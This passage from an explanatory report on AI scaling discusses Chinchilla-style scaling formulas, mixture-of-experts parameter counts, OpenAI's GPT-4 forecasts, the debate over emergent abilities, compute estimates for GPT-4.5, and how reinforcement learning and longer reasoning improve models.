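| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 | about 20 |

The last column is for a training budget like Chinchilla's. It is calculated from the condition that, at the best model size, shifting a little compute from text to parameters does not change the loss. This happens when α times the size penalty equals β times the text penalty. For Chinchilla, the original formula gives 0.028 and 0.046 respectively, which would mean that a smaller model trained on more text would have had a lower loss for the same compute. The corrected formula gives 0.028 for both.

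The correction therefore supports the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla and makes the formula consistent with the study's other two methods. It also roughly halves Chinchilla's predicted lead over Gopher, with predicted losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is much less certain for the largest training runs than for the models used to derive it. *Skaling* (2026) adds another fitted exponent to the formula, so that the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. At the compute of today's leading models, the best ratios under the old and new formulas differ by up to a factor of 100. Both formulas are extrapolations at that scale, so developers who need to know the best ratio have to run their own experiments.

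### Total and active parameters

Since Chinchilla, the number of parameters has become ambiguous. Most leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. An ordinary, "dense" model uses all of them. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) describes a mixture-of-experts design in which some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them will process each token. Fedus and Zoph trained some of these models up to seven times faster than comparable dense ones on the same hardware.

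Such a model has a total parameter count, which includes every expert, and an active count, which includes only the parameters used to process one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. The table compares it with four well-known models from 2025, using their developers' figures.

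| Model | Developer | Year | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2025 | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 2026 | 816 | 42 | 5.1% |

Kimi K2 is the largest of these by total count, but DeepSeek-R1 and Muse Spark Open do more arithmetic per token. Muse Spark Open has nearly five times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only a quarter as many per token. Whether it is the larger model depends on the purpose of the comparison. Neither count is enough to judge capability, since GPT-3 is far weaker than any model in the table.

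A model can improve while its parameter count stays the same. Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing it for download in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the extra training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence.

### Small models trained for longer

Developers also train many small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 1,875 tokens per parameter, or more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

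The corrected formula shows why this can be a good bargain. It gives such a model a loss of about 2.02. A model with 33 billion parameters, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But running it would take four times as much compute for every token. The small model needs an extra 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP in training and saves 5 × 10^10 on each token it processes, so it becomes the cheaper of the two after about 12 trillion tokens. At the rate at which OpenAI's models were reportedly producing text in early 2024, that is about three months of use. (The formula comes from DeepMind's data and from much shorter training, so these figures are only a rough guide to Llama.)

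Another way to improve a small model is distillation, in which a developer trains it to imitate a larger one. The small model may train on text that the large model generated, or it may learn to match the probabilities that the large model assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the single token in the original text.

DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model, it solved 47%. The distilled model's parameter count does not reflect its training on the output of a much larger model.

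### What the count still predicts

Parameter counts remain a good guide to the hardware a model needs. Memory depends on the total count, because the router may send the next token to any expert. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) puts the model's file at about 1.5 terabytes, roughly two bytes per parameter. Developers can save space by storing each parameter less precisely, though this usually lowers quality somewhat. Meta advertises the model for use on Apple desktop computers, presumably with compression of this kind or with several machines working together.

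The computation per token depends on the number of active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, Muse Spark Open uses about 84 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same total size would use 1.6 trillion. But a model with a tenth as many active parameters as another uses as much compute if it reasons for ten times as many tokens.

Among models built and trained the same way, size and the amount of training text together still predict loss well. This regularity allowed OpenAI to forecast some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models, while outsiders were arguing about how many parameters it would have.

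## Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller training runs

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its parameter count or training compute. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the company had accurately forecast some of the model's results from models trained with a thousandth or less of GPT-4's compute. This is one of the clearest cases of a compute total predicting something about an AI system in advance. OpenAI made the forecasts because a developer can try many settings on a small model, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat.

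### Fitting a curve to small runs

For the loss, OpenAI used this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is a floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. It measured loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly what the curve predicted.

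To see how such a fit works, suppose a developer trains three small models, each with a hundred times the compute of the one before.

| Share of the large model's compute | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 4.2 | measured |
| 10^−6 | 2.6 | measured |
| 10^−4 | 1.8 | measured |
| 10^−2 | 1.4 | forecast |
| 1 | 1.2 | forecast |

The loss falls by 1.6 and then by 0.8. If each further hundredfold increase again halves the improvement, the next two drops are 0.4 and 0.2, and the large model ends at 1.2. If this pattern continued forever, the loss would approach a floor of 1.0. In the formula, a is 0.2, b is about −0.15 and c is 1.0.

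Leaving out the floor and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the same three losses would give a forecast of 0.76 for the large model, which is lower than any model could reach. Small measurement errors also produce larger errors in the forecast. If the third model's loss were measured as 1.85 instead of 1.80, the forecast would rise from 1.20 to 1.33.

Developers therefore use more than three runs. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* recommends training models across a range of sizes and including measurements from partway through each run, except the noisy ones from the first 10 billion tokens. It puts the best achievable error at about 4%, because chance differences between runs affect the loss. An error of 4% on a loss of 2 is 0.08, which is more than Chinchilla's predicted lead over Gopher. A forecast that looks close on a chart can therefore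 be too rough to show which of two good models is better.

### What has to stay the same

The three fitted numbers apply to only one training recipe. If the large model gets cleaner text or a better architecture, it follows a different curve, and the small runs no longer predict its final loss. Similarly, Belle's results could predict the strength of Deep Blue, which used the same basic method, but not that of AlphaZero, which used a different one.

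Keeping the recipe fixed means using the same rule to choose each setting at each size, even if the settings themselves differ. Giving every model the same warm-up period, as Kaplan and colleagues did, distorts the fit. The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, publishes such a rule for a set of models called Delphi. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one part of the rule multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion / T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This part therefore gives a model trained on 250 billion tokens a quarter of the learning rate it gives a model trained on 2.5 billion.

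### From loss to working programs

A loss of 1.2 means little to someone who wants to know what a model can do. OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI found that, averaged over problems, it approximately followed this law:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

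If the left side falls from 4 to 2 to 1 as compute grows, the typical pass rate rises from 2% to 14% to 37%. The logarithm makes the small models informative because it clearly separates a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in a hundred, even though the first scores practically zero on an ordinary test.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4 finished training, it registered predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report charts the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

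The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method works only if every model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It can therefore predict how a weak ability will improve, but not when a new one will appear. OpenAI also published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders cannot verify when it made them.

Forecasting was harder from outside the company. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* reviews an independent forecaster's prediction, based on an estimate of GPT-4's loss, that the model would score 79.4% on the exam benchmark MMLU. It scored 86.4%. The forecaster was right that GPT-4 would beat the previous record of 75.2%, but expected less than half of the actual improvement. OpenAI's report doesn't mention an advance forecast for GPT-4's best-known result, a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where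 GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on every task. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) recounts that larger models were more likely to repeat the popular misconceptions tested by TruthfulQA. This is consistent with a falling loss, since a model that predicts human writing better will also predict common human mistakes better.

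*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find more tasks like this. Entrants had to submit a set of test questions and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. Eleven of the more than eighty entries won prizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) then tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as model size increased, then rose again.

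The paper's explanation is that each of these tasks contains an easier task that distracts the model. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winners, the model reads how a bet turned out and has to judge whether it was worth taking at the given odds. The easier task is to check whether the person won. A small model can do neither, a medium-sized one learns the easier task and gives worse answers, and a large one learns to use the odds. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on this task, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

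### The dispute over sudden jumps

Other abilities seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply.

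| Task | Model family | Training compute at which scores rose (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering TruthfulQA questions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

OpenAI's researchers suggested that GPT-3's basic design might be why it scored no better than chance on the last task, but PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and more compute. The thresholds can also vary for the same task. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data could lower them, and that the same ability appeared at different amounts of compute in different model families.

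In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole number right with probability p^5.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
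|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

As the model improves by the same amount at each step, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When that share is 0.2%, the model would probably get no answers fully correct on a test with 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two strict ways of scoring. The GPT-3 models available to them were also widely spaced in size, at 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so any change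 between the last two would look sudden.

The same arithmetic suggests why OpenAI's law for programming problems worked. If a program of L tokens is correct with probability p^L, then −log(pass rate) is L times −log p, which is L times the loss on each token. When that loss falls smoothly with compute, so does the average −log(pass rate) that OpenAI chose to predict, without sudden jumps of this kind.

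The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already reported that the loss on six of their tasks improved smoothly while the scores stayed flat, and warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. The jump is real for users either way, because a sum with even one wrong digit is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether any jumps remain after the scoring is corrected. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several jumps that do, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where scores jumped even with partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues also question the Brier score, one of the smooth measures used to argue against emergence. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives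 to the possible answers, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, yet neither has learned anything about the questions. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly before a model has any ability. Du and colleagues found that some abilities stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous measures.

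So the scoring explains most of the known jumps, but probably not all of them.

### The wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast because a forecast needs the probability a model gives to every wrong answer, as well as to the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains this problem and examines five model families on twelve well-known benchmarks. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it gives each of the three wrong answers 0.2, but fails if it gives one of them 0.6.

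To see how much this reduces predictability, the researchers measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute. On the ARC Challenge, a science test for schoolchildren, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, this was true of only 40% of questions. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers lowered the share further.

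The fluctuations don't cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer. The Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability either, which weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that a continuous measure is enough. But the probabilities of wrong answers often rose with those of right ones as compute grew, so they may be predictable too.

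### How many benchmarks follow a simple law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often a simple law links loss to test scores. They reanalyzed data from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, in which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) had proposed a law for average scores. On 18 of the 46 individual tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line once the loss was transformed. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or rose in a sudden S-shape.

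This doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable. An S-shaped rise is regular but hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Some tasks also look irregular because the models cover too narrow a range. BoolQ, for example, showed no trend among models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but it did in the other study's data, which covered a wider range of losses. All 46 results also come from one project, whose choices may have affected many tasks at once.

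Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models trained on different data. They compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better when they measured it on computer code.

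Average scores across several benchmarks track loss more regularly than scores on individual tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Their average scores on five benchmarks all fell on one curve when plotted against loss. For harder tests, on which small models score near chance, the paper used the probability the models gave to the right answer instead of accuracy. Its results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, because an average can follow a regular curve even when some of the tasks in it don't.

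### Lines through families of models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for regularities in published scores without training any models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a few underlying abilities explained much of the variation in scores. Within some model families, these abilities rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

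The lines that Ho and colleagues fitted to the three Llama families differ considerably in slope. For comparison, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the same scale.

| Models | Capability gained from ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 |
| All models with a compute estimate, whatever their recipe | 0.51 |

The slope for all models together is the steepest because larger models also tend to be newer and have better recipes. Treating this slope as the effect of compute repeats the mistake of crediting hardware with all the progress in chess programs. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so much less than the older families, and they trust its slope least. Four models per family are enough to show that capability rises with compute, but too few to test well whether the line is straight.

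Scores on a single benchmark can jump even if capability rises steadily. At the average slope of the three families, ten times the compute adds roughly ten points on the ECI. On the steep curve for ARC-AGI, a model at 130 on the ECI should score only about 4%, while one at 150 should score 72%. Someone who had tested only models up to 130 would have seen almost no sign of that increase.

### Forecasts made in public

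Marin has since tested forecasts like OpenAI's with models that anyone can examine. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Delphi suite of 81 small training runs and seven larger ones set aside to check predictions. The largest run used 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times as much as the largest of the 81 small runs. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's advance forecast missed the losses of the seven larger runs by 0.018 on average. This corresponds to an error of about 2% in the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token.

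The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the small runs, missed by 0.149, eight times as much. All 88 runs shared one recipe, so an accurate forecast depended on the shape of the curve as well as on a fixed recipe. *Meta Models* reached an error of 0.009 with a general-purpose prediction program, but only after the results existed, so this is a weaker test than the team's own forecast.

In 2026 Marin also published a loss forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the predicted loss as 2.252 and reports that the finished model achieved a lower loss, which is a better result but still a forecasting error.

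These tests are easier to trust than OpenAI's because outsiders can compare the prediction with the result. But they are much smaller, since a run of 10^23 FLOP uses about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The forecasts are also of loss, which is the easiest thing to predict.

The forecasts also cover only pretraining. This mattered little for GPT-4, which did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after OpenAI adjusted it with reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to pretraining runs could therefore account for most of what produced its exam scores. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning contributed much more to the performance of later models.

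## GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest language model yet. It did worse on mathematics and science than smaller models that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning, using comparatively little compute. GPT-5, released in August, scored far higher, and OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than it had used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until then, each whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before.

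### Where the larger model won and lost

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, the company's 2024 general-purpose model, and with o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering. Most of the scores for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, come from *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI published five months earlier.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
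|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | – | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | – | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | – | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 47 | 15 |

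GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, so the larger training run produced a better model. It also answered more factual questions correctly than any of the other models. o3-mini solved more than twice as many of the competition problems as GPT-4.5 but answered only 15% of the factual questions correctly, presumably because a small model can store fewer facts. GPT-4.5 scored higher on one of the two programming tests, and o3-mini scored higher on the other.

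OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest language model but "not a frontier model". METR tested an early version and put its time horizon at around 30 minutes, with results between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 later solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, about twice GPT-4.5's share.

### Estimating the training runs

For GPT-4.5, there is better evidence about the machine than about the model. From satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and another analyst's estimate, Epoch AI puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days in 2024. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. In its cost estimates for other developers, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of top speed in pretraining. The middle of each range gives:

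70,000 chips × 127.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 25% ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimate ranges from 5 × 10^25, using every low value, to 5 × 10^26, using every high one. The middle value is nine times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, and marks it as low-precision. Where developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't be used to check whether compute predicts capability, because the method is based on the assumption that it does. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models, since their scores also depend on the length of their reasoning.

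The same list gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra training for each of OpenAI's early reasoning models used 1–30% of its base model's compute. If o1 started from GPT-4o, which is likely but unconfirmed, its total was at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the middle value for GPT-4.5.

The comparison with GPT-5 is less direct, and much of the argument for it is about OpenAI's circumstances. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for later training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training achieves the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods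 to GPT-4.5, but it didn't have time to run the extra experiments and prepare the extra training problems while Anthropic was beating it at coding.

Epoch AI's claim covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

### How a model learns to reason at length

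Developers teach reasoning with tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning each time, and each attempt receives a reward. The training software then compares each attempt with the group:

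advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Nobody has to show the model a good solution. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one failed.

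If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, which is one reason it complements pretraining but can't replace it.

The gains were large for the compute involved. In tests by Epoch AI, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and o1 at its high reasoning setting scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using that much compute for more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

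DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a cleaner comparison because its base model is known. Its score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Estimates of the compute this took vary, but even the highest is small for such a gain. Epoch AI puts it at a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75%. The lower figure matches the ratio of chip-hours, 100,000 for reinforcement learning to about 2.7 million for pretraining. A ratio in FLOP should be lower, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating text, which uses them less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes they run at 5–20% of top speed in this stage, which would bring the share down to about 2%.

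Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then uses it to estimate how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is about nine times the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Estimates for other tests and for a pair of Claude models also centre on a factor of ten, but range from one to a hundred.

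Reasoning training hardly improved some abilities. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit, including a test of locating photographs on a map. OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing and editing. Mathematics may have gained so much partly because its answers are easy to check. Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, so an average over them may overstate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

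### Better training or longer thinking

Reasoning models also use far more inference compute, which can raise a model's score even when its parameters are fixed. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the gains from training from the gains from longer answers. He used scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason for longer or shorter periods, and assumed that its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate what it would have scored with answers as short as the base model's. The difference between that estimate and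 the base model's score is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain from training at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but pays for those tokens every time someone asks a question.

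Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and attributed about half of the gain to training. It counted everything that Claude 3.7 gained with extended thinking switched off as training. But even then the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of that gain came from longer answers, which Ord's method corrects for. The two analyses also use different units, since Epoch AI divides a multiple of pretraining compute and Ord divides percentage points.

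Under either split, Anthropic still needed the training to get most of the gain. The base model had not learned to use a chain of reasoning 30 times as long until reinforcement learning taught it to, so the 28-point gain on MATH required both the training and the longer reasoning. Ord's numbers are good for estimating what the improvement costs to use, but less useful for working out what caused it.

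Another reason not to treat every increase in inference compute as a sign of worsening returns is that the model may be doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would cost for the same task. If one model spends 50 cents on a job that would cost $10 for a person to do, and its successor spends $50 on a job that would cost $1,000, the successor has used a hundred times as much compute but the same 5% of the human cost. By this definition, inference scaling means that performance improves only because the AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost.

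### The shape of the returns

When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss, it could rely on years of work on scaling laws for pretraining. Developers had nothing comparable for reinforcement learning until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) looking for a similar law. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, tested it on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

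R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. For example, a model might start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60% and reach the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1.

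| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last tripling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 90,000 | 56% | 6 |
| 270,000 | 58.6% | 2.6 |

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing methods into a recipe they called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run, then continued the run to 100,000. The model's scores stayed close to the prediction. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a forecast based on the first 16,000 GPU-hours was also accurate up to 45,000.

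Recipes differed in both their ceilings and how fast they approached them. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling of those compared, at 61%. Some choices that looked worse in short runs did better in long ones, so a developer who picked a recipe by its early results could easily pick the wrong one. For example, letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Larger batches of problems had the same effect.

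These forecasts cover a two- to threefold increase in compute, compared with ten-thousandfold for OpenAI's. Each predicts the rest of a training run from its beginning. Developers can't use them to predict how a model a thousand times larger will respond to the same training.

It is also uncertain where the ceiling lies in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs end long before scores level off. It compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the data almost perfectly and reliably predicted average scores at up to twice the compute, though they did less well on coding and planning. Since the simpler law has no ceiling and fitted equally well, the S-curve's good fit is weak evidence that a ceiling is near.

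Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's benchmark results to argue that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Such increases were practical at first only because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. A hundredfold increase doubles the total, and a 10,000-fold increase multiplies it by a hundred.

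This arithmetic is sound, but it assumes the recipe stays the same. ScaleRL's gains over earlier recipes show that reinforcement learning can become more efficient too. The best models' scores on the ECI were still rising in late 2026, about a year after Ord's analysis.

### What a single sum leaves out

The usual estimate of training compute adds the FLOP used in pretraining and later training. This total is misleading for o1. If reinforcement learning added 10% to GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, o1's total was 4.2 × 10^25, which makes the two models look nearly equal. But judged by its science score, o1 performed as if it had received about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining.

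Giving each FLOP of reinforcement learning a higher weight would not solve the problem for long, because the value of that FLOP depends on the base model and on how much reinforcement learning the model has already had. The ratio of reasoning training to pretraining was also changing fast. In 2025 Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind staff, estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At tenfold every four months, reasoning training that starts at 1% of a pretraining run's compute would match that run in eight months.

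Compute totals leave out some of the compute used to develop a model, such as the compute used to generate its training material. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text that GPT-4o had written, and producing that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. For Kimi K2, models generated whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

The totals also omit reward models, which are separate models that score attempts when no simple program can. A developer may need millions of sample answers to train one. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a general-purpose reward model, or "universal verifier", for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

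Experiments are probably a larger omission than any of these. At $2 per chip-hour, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $430 million by the middle estimate, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Much of the rest must have gone to testing training recipes and to runs that never became products.

Capability can also rise after training ends, without changing the training FLOP count. OpenAI's o3 scores significantly higher with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes the same model much better at programming by connecting it to files and other software.

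### A pause or an end

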